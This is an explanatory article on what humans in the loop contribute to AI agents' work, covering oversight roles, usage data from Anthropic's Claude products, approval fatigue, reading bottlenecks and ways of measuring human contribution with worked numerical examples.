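# Humans in the loop of AI-assisted work, and how much they improve what the AI produces

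## What it means for a human to be in the loop

A human in the loop is a person whose input or consent is part of how an AI system completes a task. Examples include a radiologist who reads a scan that software has already marked up, an office worker who corrects a chatbot's draft, and a programmer who lets software edit files but reviews each change first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise the use of force, and in machine learning to supply corrections that the next model could learn from. These senses have since merged, and lawmakers rely on the merged meaning in rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems.

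### Models, training and agents

A language model is a program that produces text using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network affect one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first run the model through billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. They then refine it on narrower sets of examples and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may depend on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Training here means all the steps that set the model's abilities before a user works with it.

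A user's message becomes part of the input for the model's current reply but does not change the model's weights. It has no further effect unless the product stores it or the developer later uses the conversation for further training.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition, and the companies that sell agents emphasise different properties. OpenAI stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and tool use. In practice, a chatbot's mistake has no effect until someone acts on the text, but an agent's mistake, such as deleting a file, can take effect before anyone has reviewed its output.

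### The parts a person can play

Suppose the owner of a small firm has an agent pay the month's invoices. She can take part in at least seven ways.

| Part | What the owner does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Tells the agent to pay everything due by the 30th | What counts as success |
| Supplying information | Mentions that a supplier has changed banks, which no file records | Facts the agent could not have found |
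| Steering | Notices the agent working through disputed bills and tells it to skip them | The remaining steps |
| Choosing or editing | Picks one of several draft letters to a supplier and softens a line | The finished product |
| Approving | Consents to a batch of fourteen payments | Whether a proposed action happens |
| Overriding | Reverses the agent's finding that an invoice is a duplicate | A decision the agent has already reached |
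| Taking over | Logs in to the bank and makes the last payment by hand | Who does the work |

These roles overlap, since taking over is an extreme form of steering, but they differ in what the person sees. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its execution. For example, the owner who approves "pay fourteen invoices" cannot spot a wrong digit in an account number. A person can also do more than catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists other contributions, such as context, preferences, expertise and the ability to adapt when requirements change partway through the work.

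Products tend to combine the human's parts in the work into a role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five such roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate each with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and the same model and tools. An operator does the planning and gets suggested search terms from the agent. A collaborator divides the work with the agent and can take control of any part. A consultant comments on the agent's plan but may not be able to edit its output directly. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs consent for something consequential. An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user.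 They conclude that developers choose it separately from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent can be designed to stop and ask at every step.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" come largely from the debate over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how involved a person is in firing them. With a human in the loop, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and fires under the supervision of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects targets and fires without any human input. In the invoice example, the owner is in the loop if each payment waits for her approval, on the loop if payments go out while she watches and can stop them, and out of the loop if she learns of them only afterwards,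 from the bank statement.

Having a person on the loop helps only to the extent that they can step in. The operator of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to override it, according to an expert cited by Human Rights Watch. The organisation counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. The supervisor of an AI agent that makes forty changes a minute could have similarly little time to intervene.

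Systems also differ in whether the human or the software makes the decision. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two examples. In the first, software recommends videos and people correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The software decides, and the corrections guide it. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's injured knee, and software suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician decides, and could treat the patient without the software, though perhaps less well. Natarajan and colleagues would reserve "human in the loop" for cases like the first and call the second "AI in the loop". In everyday usage "human in the loop" covers both, but researchers should measure the software's accuracy in the first case and the patient's health in the second.

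Agents blur this distinction. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, describe a mixed arrangement in which the agent makes most routine decisions and people handle exceptions, so authority changes hands several times within one job. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, calls the human-in-the-loop principle incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI. It argues that an officer using a narrow tool judges whether one output makes sense in a wider context that the officer knows. A general-purpose system also does the officer's analysis, and checking that analysis properly takes the time and expertise the system was supposed to save. This seems right when checking takes about as much work as doing the task, but many tasks are much quicker to check than to do. For example,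 it takes an hour to find a suitable flight and a few seconds to see that the date is wrong.

### Three scores

A person's contribution to AI-assisted work is the difference between the result with them and the result without them, with everything else held fixed. Measuring it requires three scores on the same tasks: the human alone (H), the AI alone (A), and the two together, called joint performance (J). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two outcomes that are easy to confuse. Augmentation means that joint performance beats the human alone (J > H). Synergy means that it beats both the human alone and the AI alone (J > max(H, A)).

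In an invented trial with 100 invoices, some of them fraudulent, a clerk alone classifies 60 correctly, the software alone 80, and the clerk using the software 72. This is augmentation, because the clerk does better with the software than without it, but it isn't synergy, because the software does better alone. Whether the trial seems a success depends on the comparison. The vendor can correctly say that the software raises the clerk's accuracy by 12 points, and the firm's finance director can correctly say that accuracy is 8 points lower than if the software worked alone.

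The right comparison depends on the purpose. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, because the software can't then be used alone. A firm that is free to choose should want whichever scores best of the person, the software and the pair. What the person adds to the AI is J minus A, which is minus 8 here. If the solo scores were swapped, so that the clerk got 80 and the software 60, the clerk would add 12 points to the software's score, even though the pair would still do worse than the clerk alone.

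Researchers often don't report how well the AI does alone. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review updated as new experiments appear, gathered 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI from 420 papers. Only 171 of those effects came with a score for the AI alone. The other nine-tenths can show whether people do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether the combination does better than both the person alone and the AI alone (synergy).

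"AI alone" also needs careful definition, because someone has to write the task. In an experiment, this is usually the researcher, who states the problem clearly and attaches the necessary documents. The three-way comparison therefore measures what a person adds after the task is set, but not the skill that went into setting it. A fairer baseline is a plain request of the kind any competent user would have written. With no request at all, the AI would produce nothing and the user would appear to contribute everything. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 review that there may also be tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, which the comparison would not cover.

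Feng and colleagues propose a way to measure how much human involvement an agent needs on a set of tasks. An evaluator first runs the agent without help. If it misses a set pass mark, the evaluator adds a user who may only approve or reject, then one who may also give advice, and so on up the levels. The measure is the lowest level of involvement at which the agent passes.

### Presence and influence

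An employee who clicks "approve" on each of an agent's actions without reading it still meets the definition of a human in the loop, because the agent can't act without his consent. But a script that clicked the same button would produce the same results, so he does nothing to improve their quality.

Suppose one reviewer approves every request without reading it, while another reads each one carefully and approves them all because they are all sound. The two leave identical records. They differ in what they would do with a bad request, which a log of good requests can't show. Finding out whether a reviewer has any influence therefore takes cases in which the agent is wrong, whether they arise by chance or an experimenter plants them. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* accordingly recommends that evaluators measure detection, the quality of interventions, how long they take and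 whether things recover afterwards, since the presence of an approval button doesn't establish any of these. Mitchell and colleagues call the drift towards approving requests unread "approval fatigue", and measurement is needed to find out how common it is and how much harm it does.

Requiring an employee to approve an AI's action may still be useful even if he clicks without reading. It makes him answerable for the action and gives him a chance to refuse if something alarms him. These reasons for keeping a person in the loop are unrelated to improving the output.

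### The charge of humanwashing

Some critics would drop the phrase "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level" of the decision process, practically meaningless. Their title is modelled on "greenwashing" and refers to companies that mention a human in the loop to make a system look good without saying what the human does. They also object to the metaphor. Early engineering diagrams of remote-controlled machinery showed a real loop, in which information travelled from sensors to an operator and instructions travelled back. A system that scores loan applications has no such return path. In everyday use, being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means being told things, usually without being expected to act on them.

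Wilson and colleagues read the EU's data protection law as granting certain rights to an explanation only for decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation that adds a human in name only may therefore remove a protection from the people it makes decisions about.

In practice, "human in the loop" can describe very different levels of involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that 73% of the tool calls it sampled from its customers' agents "appear to have a human in the loop in some way". A model made that classification from the context visible to it, and the figure does not distinguish people who studied each step from those who had merely started the job. In *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (2026), Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues gave 244 consultants the same business problem and the same model, GPT-4, without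 giving any of them different instructions on how to use it. All of the consultants were in the loop, but about 60% argued back and forth with the model throughout, 14% used it for selected subtasks, and 27% handed over whole workflows and accepted the results with little or no change. Candelon and colleagues add that someone who accepts a first draft and someone who accepts the tenth after a long argument with the model can look the same in a company's statistics on how much staff edit.

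The criticism holds when the phrase "human in the loop" is used without further detail. It does not show that people contribute nothing, and Wilson and colleagues do not claim that. They want readers to ask whether the human takes part in training or in the live decision, what effect that has, and what evidence there is for that effect.

### The central claim

The claim at issue is that a person chatting with an agent adds little to its performance compared with what the model learned in training. Someone who holds this view expects results to change a lot when a newer model replaces an older one, but only a little when one reasonably clear user replaces another, because training draws on far more text and practice than anyone can type into a conversation. The claim is about how much the person changes the result, not who should have authority over the payment or the prescription, so someone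 could accept it in full and still want a human signature on both.

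## How often people still direct, check and approve AI work

People can affect an agent's work only by giving it input, so it helps to know how often they do. Frequency doesn't measure how much the input improves the result, since one sentence at the start of a job may help more than forty approvals along the way. But someone who sends a single request and never checks back contributes only through that request.

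Researchers can measure how many messages a person sends per task, how long an agent runs between human inputs, what share of its actions the person approves one by one, and how often the person interrupts it. They can also try to estimate how much of the output anyone reads, but this is the hardest to measure because logs record only that text was displayed, not whether anyone looked at it. These measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a programmer who turns off approval requests and watches the screen instead will approve fewer actions but probably interrupt the agent more often.

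Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has access to its own products' logs and has published figures that bear on how often people direct, check and approve AI work. Software work accounts for nearly half of the actions its customers' agents take.

### Coding sessions

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing software. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its default settings require the user's approval for every file it writes and every command it runs. Users can switch these requests off or choose an intermediate setting, auto mode, in which a second program checks each action instead of the user, looking for signs of damage such as the deletion of many files.

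In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median run lasted about 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. Only the longest runs grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then falling somewhat.

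The rise in run length was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. If better models were the only cause, run length should have jumped with new releases, so Anthropic also credits growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product. It concludes that people give existing models less freedom than the models could handle. That is plausible, but run length is a rough measure of freedom, because a faster model finishes sooner and a stuck agent can run for a long time.

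More experienced users delegate more to the AI. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of runs, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. Beginners who approve each step can refuse a bad one and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This fits both trends, though Anthropic says experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The most experienced users may also have been readier to delegate from the start. Everyone in the comparison had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

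Even the experienced users let about nine runs in ten go without interruption, and it's unclear from the logs how many of those they were watching. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives an approval rate of 93% for permission requests, which could reflect good proposals or approval fatigue. Anthropic argues from its findings that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, but its figures do suggest that many experienced users stop approving each step when they can.

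Claude Code also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), obtaining missing passwords or access (12%) and getting approval (11%). Users interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they had changed the requirements in 5%.

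Some of these exchanges require the user's judgement, and others only their access. A user who picks between two designs may change the product, while one who pastes in a missing password is necessary to the job but adds no more to its quality than anyone else with the password would.

Other companies use Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the model. In this API traffic, Anthropic can examine single actions but not whole sessions. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. The difference is probably partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person where there was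 none.

Anthropic's staff intervened less often in AI work over the course of 2025. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* reports that human messages per task fell from 6.2 in February to 4.1 in August, while the longest chain of actions without human input grew from 9.8 to 21.2. The autonomy study found that interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled.

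Better models needing less help could explain these figures, which would support the view that users add little. But the employees were also gaining practice over the same months, the product was changing, and Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded. The figures also don't compare the same tasks with and without the interventions, so we can't tell from them whether the 3.3 that remained were worth making.

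### Chat, coding agents and the programming interface

The Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring analysis of what people use Claude for, sorts conversations into two broad kinds. In automated use, the person hands over a task with little further input ("translate this document"). In augmented use, the person learns something, works through successive versions or gets feedback. Vaccaro and colleagues use that label to mean a better result, but Anthropic uses it only for a style of conversation, so "collaborative" is a safer word here.

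Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, tracked the shares of automated and augmented use on Claude.ai, the chat product, through 2025. A few per cent of conversations fit neither category. Most automated use consists of "directive" conversations, in which Claude completes the task with minimal back-and-forth.

| Claude.ai conversations | Collaborative | Automated | Of which directive |
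|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

Delegation rose and then partly fell back. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, may have led people to work more collaboratively. They still see an underlying trend towards automation because the November share was above January's, but three data points that rise and then fall are weak evidence of a trend. Automated use does dominate API traffic, as one would expect when a company's software sends the requests.

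The percentages also make the two kinds look more distinct than they are. Anthropic counts a "feedback loop" as automated, but the user in its example lightly directs the work by asking Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared its products. The contrast was clearest for blog posts and articles. The median conversation that produced one in chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Across all kinds of output, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy. About two thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks, and the rest came from a different mix of tasks.

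Claude Code sessions run on the most capable models more often, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions on its mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that developers choose the level of autonomy separately from capability, though users also choose their product. Someone who opens a coding tool to write a blog post is likely to be technical and may already have files of notes and instructions for the agent to read, so one prompt can rely on a good deal of earlier human work.

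People gave more input in the kinds of work where the AI produced more output. Anthropic matched work conversations to occupations based on the tasks involved. In conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much text per turn as in those matched to the worst-paid third, and users took 1.53 times as many turns.

### How workers describe their use

People describe their AI use as more collaborative than it appears in the logs. For *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview 1,250 professionals recruited through crowdwork platforms. Of these, 65% described the AI's main role as collaborative and 35% as automated. In the August 2025 logs, 47% of use was collaborative and 49% was automated.

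Anthropic offers several possible reasons for the difference between the interviews and the logs. The interviewees may differ from Claude's users in general, or use other companies' models for other tasks. People may also rework a text after the chat ends, so the logs would make them look more passive than they are. Or they may think their work is more collaborative than it is. The two sources also use different units, people in the interviews and conversations in the logs. A lawyer who spends an afternoon revising one contract with Claude and then asks for nine quick translations in separate chats would reasonably call her use collaborative, but nine of her ten conversations would count as automated.

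All 125 creative professionals in the sample, including writers and artists, wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions, which suggests some wishful thinking. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that people vary in how much they delegate to AI. Candelon and colleagues' consultants ranged from those who argued with the model throughout to those who handed over whole workflows. Anthropic's autonomy study also cites Pan and colleagues (2025), who surveyed practitioners and found that the agents in actual use tend to be simple and supervised by humans. It cites Sarkar (2025) as well, who found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, which parallels the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users. Each study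 defines delegation differently, so none gives a share directly comparable to the Economic Index's.

### Human attention as the bottleneck

By 2026, Anthropic's employees had far more agents running than they could follow. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that by August, interactive agents, which an employee starts and steers, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, adds that the ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own, so the full ratio would be higher.

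In interactive sessions, these agents sat idle for about 80% of the elapsed time, waiting for a person to give an instruction, confirm a result or choose the next step. 华尔街见闻 describes the figure this way, as do Fortin (2026), in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time*, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the body of the *Fortune* article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. The *Fortune* article's summary line instead attributes 80% of session delays to waiting for people. In an hour-long session with ten minutes of delay, 80% of the delay would be eight minutes, while 80% of the elapsed time would be 48.

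The waiting figure also affects how to read the six-to-one ratio, because agent hours may or may not include waiting. If they do, the agents were active for only about 1.2 hours per human hour. If they don't, the agents' sessions were open for about thirty hours per human hour, which would mean that employees leave a great many sessions open and waiting.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle session does little harm in itself, and employees who answered every question at once without reading it would cut the waiting time but probably make the work worse. An agent's model can also be idle for reasons other than waiting for a person. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed a night in which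 agents built eleven features for a phone app over 14.6 hours. A second Claude session acted as manager, approving each plan and merging each result, but the model was still at work for only 26% of the time because tests, software builds and other steps also take time.

Reading limits people more than answering does. Wilmers and colleagues converted the agents' output into reading time, assuming 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the hours needed to read the output from one employee's agent use in a week: 12 in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would finish less than a tenth of that output.

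These are estimates of how long reading would take, not of how much people read. Engineers also have less need to read everything, since much of an agent's output is a record of intermediate steps, and they can run code to see whether it works, while a lawyer checking a contract has no such test. Still, an engineer at Anthropic can't be reviewing most of what the agents produce in any ordinary sense, and has to choose what to look at. The agents give little help with that choice, because they report minor and serious problems with the same urgency. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger.

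Employees have responded by managing the agents in bulk. They build tools to monitor agents, write standing instructions for them, and have one agent review another, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Its share of employees' interactive sessions rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. According to Fortin, the number of standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year.

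This makes human input harder to count, because a rule that an employee writes once can steer hundreds of later sessions. A fall in messages per task may partly mean that people have moved their directions into written rules. Those rules can also go out of date. One employee's name remained on an old document about company merchandise, and agents kept sending that person requests for T-shirts and mugs long after their job had changed.

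Engineers in the staff study were committing code (saving finished changes to the shared codebase) at five times the rate of six months earlier, but that rate doesn't measure the code's quality. For the study's one check on quality, Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written code with code the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no statistically significant difference in how much of the code the employee or their coworkers deleted or reversed within 90 days, 华尔街见闻 reports.

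That is mildly reassuring, but deletion reflects only the faults that somebody notices, and people who can read less than a tenth of the output will miss some. The agents' code also benefited from whatever direction and checking the employee gave it, so the comparison is between an engineer working with an agent and an engineer working alone. It doesn't measure how well the agent does without the engineer.

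## The argument that a user adds little beyond the model's training

A sceptic could take the durability of code that Anthropic's engineers had little time to read as a sign that their part in the work hardly matters. The argument for that view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's ability comes almost wholly from training.
2. What a user types is tiny beside what went into training.
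3. Changing the user changes the results less than changing the model does.
4. So removing the user would cost little.

People who argue that a user adds little usually have in mind a particular kind of work, such as the mathematics described in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026). Gowers, a mathematician, asked the model how large the numbers in a set must be for the set and the set of their sums to have given sizes. The best previous general bound grew exponentially with the size of the set. In under two hours, the model proved a bound that grows only polynomially, which is far smaller for large sets. Gowers rates the result as a reasonable chapter of a PhD. He writes that "my mathematical input was zero" and that he did nothing clever with the prompts.

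The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy holds this view about work in which a number measures success. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, he spent months tuning the training of GPT-2, an early language model, by hand. An agent then worked on it for one night and found improvements he had missed. He advises researchers in such areas to "remove yourself as the bottleneck". The premise that results depend more on the model than on the user is more widespread. "People often assume that better results come mostly from better models," a researcher told MIT Sloan, whose article describes an experiment that casts doubt on this assumption.

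The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Is Already Here* takes the opposite side. Its author had predicted that prompting would matter less as models got better at guessing what people want, but now writes "I was wrong". The author argues that skill matters more as models become more powerful, because a skilled user can get more out of them. The article discusses GPT-4o and Deep Research, which newer models have long since overtaken, and the author still expects the original prediction to come true eventually.

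### Where the ability comes from

The premise that ability comes from the model's training is close to true. Someone who can't read Portuguese does nothing to improve a model's Portuguese. But an agent also needs a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it tools and feeds back the results. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the particular pairing of the two. This weakens the premise but is little evidence that users add ability, since most never change the scaffold.

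Training can't explain why two users of the same model get different results, because it is the same for both. *Endless Forms Most Similar* (Kreminski, 2025) makes this point about software that generates stories and pictures, where only the prompt and the random seed (a number that makes the output vary by chance) can differ between two runs of one model. Users of agents may also connect different files and accounts. If one accountant's agent balances the books every month and another's repeatedly fails to, the cause is probably something the accountants did or supplied.

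Training may still explain why such differences are small. A model trained to infer what people mean from badly worded requests will give the careless accountant and the careful one nearly the same result.

Another objection is that training consists largely of human work. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, John P. Nelson wrote that language models depend completely on human knowledge and labour. *Each Instance of "AI Utility" Stems from Some Human Act(s)*, from the Data Leverage newsletter, traces every useful output back to people who recorded or ranked information. Its author argues that this holds even for a chess program that learns by exploring the game on its own, because somebody still had to write down the rules.

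AI depends partly on the work of people such as the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia, but the argument is about what the user adds to that work.

Gowers's case shows how easy it is to confuse a user's own input with what he passes on from others. The model built on a paper by Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, and Gowers says the result leant very heavily on Rajagopal's ideas. Rajagopal also asked the model, through Gowers, whether there are sets whose sums behave like those of a geometric series (1, 4, 16, 64 and so on) but whose members stay much smaller. He did not know whether such sets existed. The model constructed them in less than an hour, using an idea that Rajagopal calls original and says he would have been proud to find after a week or two. Gowers's own mathematical input may well have been zero, but he passed on a question from Rajagopal that specified what the model should look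 for.

### What a few words can do

Kreminski's analysis supports the premise about the amount of text. A 1,500-word story reflects roughly 1,500 decisions or more, and a user who types one sentence leaves nearly all of them to the model.

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turn this idea into a formula. They define the information in a text y as I(y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model would produce the text with no prompt. The less likely the text, the more information it carries. I(y | x) is the same quantity once the model has seen the user's input x, and the human contribution is

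φ = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y).

If a text carries 200 bits of information without the prompt and 168 with it, the human contribution is 32/200, or 16%. Xie and colleagues report the same score for a real request for fifty words about an animal that is half elephant and half mouse, and 93% for a request to rewrite a pasted story in the second person.

The formula measures how much of the output the user determined, not how much the user improved it. Someone who pastes in a dull story and has the model change "he" to "you" scores very high, even though the story is still dull. Xie and colleagues warn against equating their measure with creativity or originality.

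A very short instruction can also rule out nearly everything the user doesn't want. "Pay the disputed invoices" and "list the disputed invoices" differ by one word, but an agent told to pay them when the owner wanted a list will send out money the owner meant to keep. One bit of information can choose between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options, so ten bits can pick one out of about a thousand.

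Gwern's *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* applies this kind of count to pictures. A blogger who takes the first image from a prompt of one to three words adds fewer than 10 bits. For one illustration, Gwern added up to 65 bits by a generous estimate, but only about 20 of them came from the typed prompt. Most of the rest came from choosing among samples and from thousands of earlier ratings that had tuned the software to Gwern's taste.

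Longer prompts don't always add more, either. A user might ask for a five-paragraph essay with a clear thesis and a conclusion instead of just "an essay", but *slop in slop out* (2026) points out that the model would have written it that way anyway.

Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, reports a case in which one message from a researcher seems to have mattered a great deal. An agent ran 50 experiments to find a better way to train a language model on people's preferences. According to *When does an AI metric agree with humans?*, the two attempts it kept scored 0.464 and 0.492, where chance is 0.5. A researcher then asked the agent to review its work and name what it hadn't tried. It suggested kinds of change it hadn't explored, and the scores rose to between 0.628 and 0.648. This is a single case, from a company that sells access to human raters, and a timer sending the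 same message every 50 experiments might have done as well.

Such messages can be rare. *Human-in-the-loop as local-minima escape*, by cybertronai, describes a session in which a person typed 40 prompts while the main agent took 1,026 turns. The log attributed 192 messages to the user, but most were reports from other agents, so that count overstates how much the person typed.

A user may also supply facts that no training could contain.

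### Which users, and which models

Experiments suggest that whether changing the user matters less than changing the model depends on the task. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, attribute about half of the gain from a newer image model to better prompts when people had to copy a picture, but only about 7% when they designed a logo. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) found a relatively small gap between simulated expert and non-expert users of an agent.

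Whether the premise holds also depends on how much the users differ from each other and how much the models do. Replacing a 2019 model with a current one will change the results more than replacing one competent accountant with another, but replacing the accountant with a ten-year-old will probably change them more than moving to the next minor version of the model.

### Three meanings of contribution

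So far, "contribution" has meant the effect of removing an input, which is the result with the input minus the result without it. These effects don't have to add up to the total result. Suppose an agent completes 90% of its jobs when it has both a trained model and a request, and none when either is missing. Removing either one lowers the completion rate by 90 percentage points, so the two contributions add up to 180 points even though the total result is 90.

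An input's share of variance is the proportion of the differences between cases that goes with differences in that input. It depends heavily on which cases the researcher includes. If every clerk in an office pastes in the same instructions, those instructions explain none of the variance, even if they double the success rate. The same is true of the model if every clerk uses the same one. In *Model or Scaffold?*, the model's share rises from 53% to 81% when the analysis keeps only models that ran in at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that ran with at least two models. The share also depends on statistical assumptions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares eight ways of dividing the credit for agents' success between the model and the agent's design, because the division is "not uniquely determined".

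The Shapley share is an input's effect averaged over all the orders in which the inputs can be added. Order matters because the input added first may produce a gain that another input could have produced. Jahani and colleagues used only one order. They ran the old prompts on the new model, attributed that improvement to the model, and attributed the rest of the gain to prompting. Starting with the new prompts on the old model could give a different split, and they acknowledge that the two effects may interact. Shapley shares average the effects over both orders and always add up to the total gain.

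### Two worked examples

An interaction effect is how much one input's effect depends on the level of another. Suppose a firm has agents check expense claims, using a weak model and a strong one, with and without a page of guidance from an experienced clerk. These invented figures are the percentages of claims the agent handles correctly.

| Expense claims | No guidance | With guidance | Gain from guidance |
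|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Strong model | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Gain from the strong model | 60 | 34 | −26 |

Guidance adds 30 points to the weak model's score and 4 to the strong one's, so the interaction is 4 − 30 = −26 points. This could happen if the strong model had already learned most of what the clerk wrote down.

The Shapley shares average each factor's contribution over both orders, starting from the weak model without guidance, which scores 20. If the firm upgrades the model first, the model adds 60 points and guidance then adds 4. If it introduces guidance first, guidance adds 30 and the model then adds 34. The model's share is (60 + 34)/2 = 47 points and guidance's is (4 + 30)/2 = 17, which together make up the full gain of 64 points, from 20 to 84. An analyst who used only one order could credit guidance with either 6% or 47% of the gain.

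The shares of variance come from the averages. The two models average 35 and 82, each 23.5 points from the overall mean of 58.5. The scores without and with guidance average 50 and 67, each 8.5 from the mean. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which tested five models in different scaffolds on medical tasks, gives the general formula for the interaction, which is the actual score minus the score the two averages predict. For the strong model with guidance, they predict 82 + 67 − 58.5 = 90.5, and the actual score of 84 is 6.5 lower. Squaring 23.5, 8.5 and 6.5 and dividing each square by their total gives shares of 83% for the model, 11% for guidance and 6% for the interaction.

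Now suppose the firm has agents analyse its sales figures, and the guidance is a statistician's advice that the weak model can barely follow.

| Sales analysis | No guidance | With guidance | Gain from guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Strong model | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Gain from the strong model | 30 | 65 | +35 |

The interaction is now 40 − 5 = +35. The Shapley shares are (30 + 65)/2 = 47.5 for the model and (5 + 40)/2 = 22.5 for guidance.

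| What guidance contributes | Expense claims | Sales analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of removal, strong model | 4 points | 40 points |
| Share of variance | 11% | 16% |
| Shapley share | 17 points | 22.5 points |

The full tables show that guidance is close to useless for expense claims once the firm has the strong model, but that in sales analysis it became far more valuable when the model improved. A better model will probably make guidance even less useful for expense claims. A manager who saw only the shares would miss this difference. The two jobs would look much alike, with the model mattering most and guidance helping somewhat, and the manager would probably expect the same of the next model.

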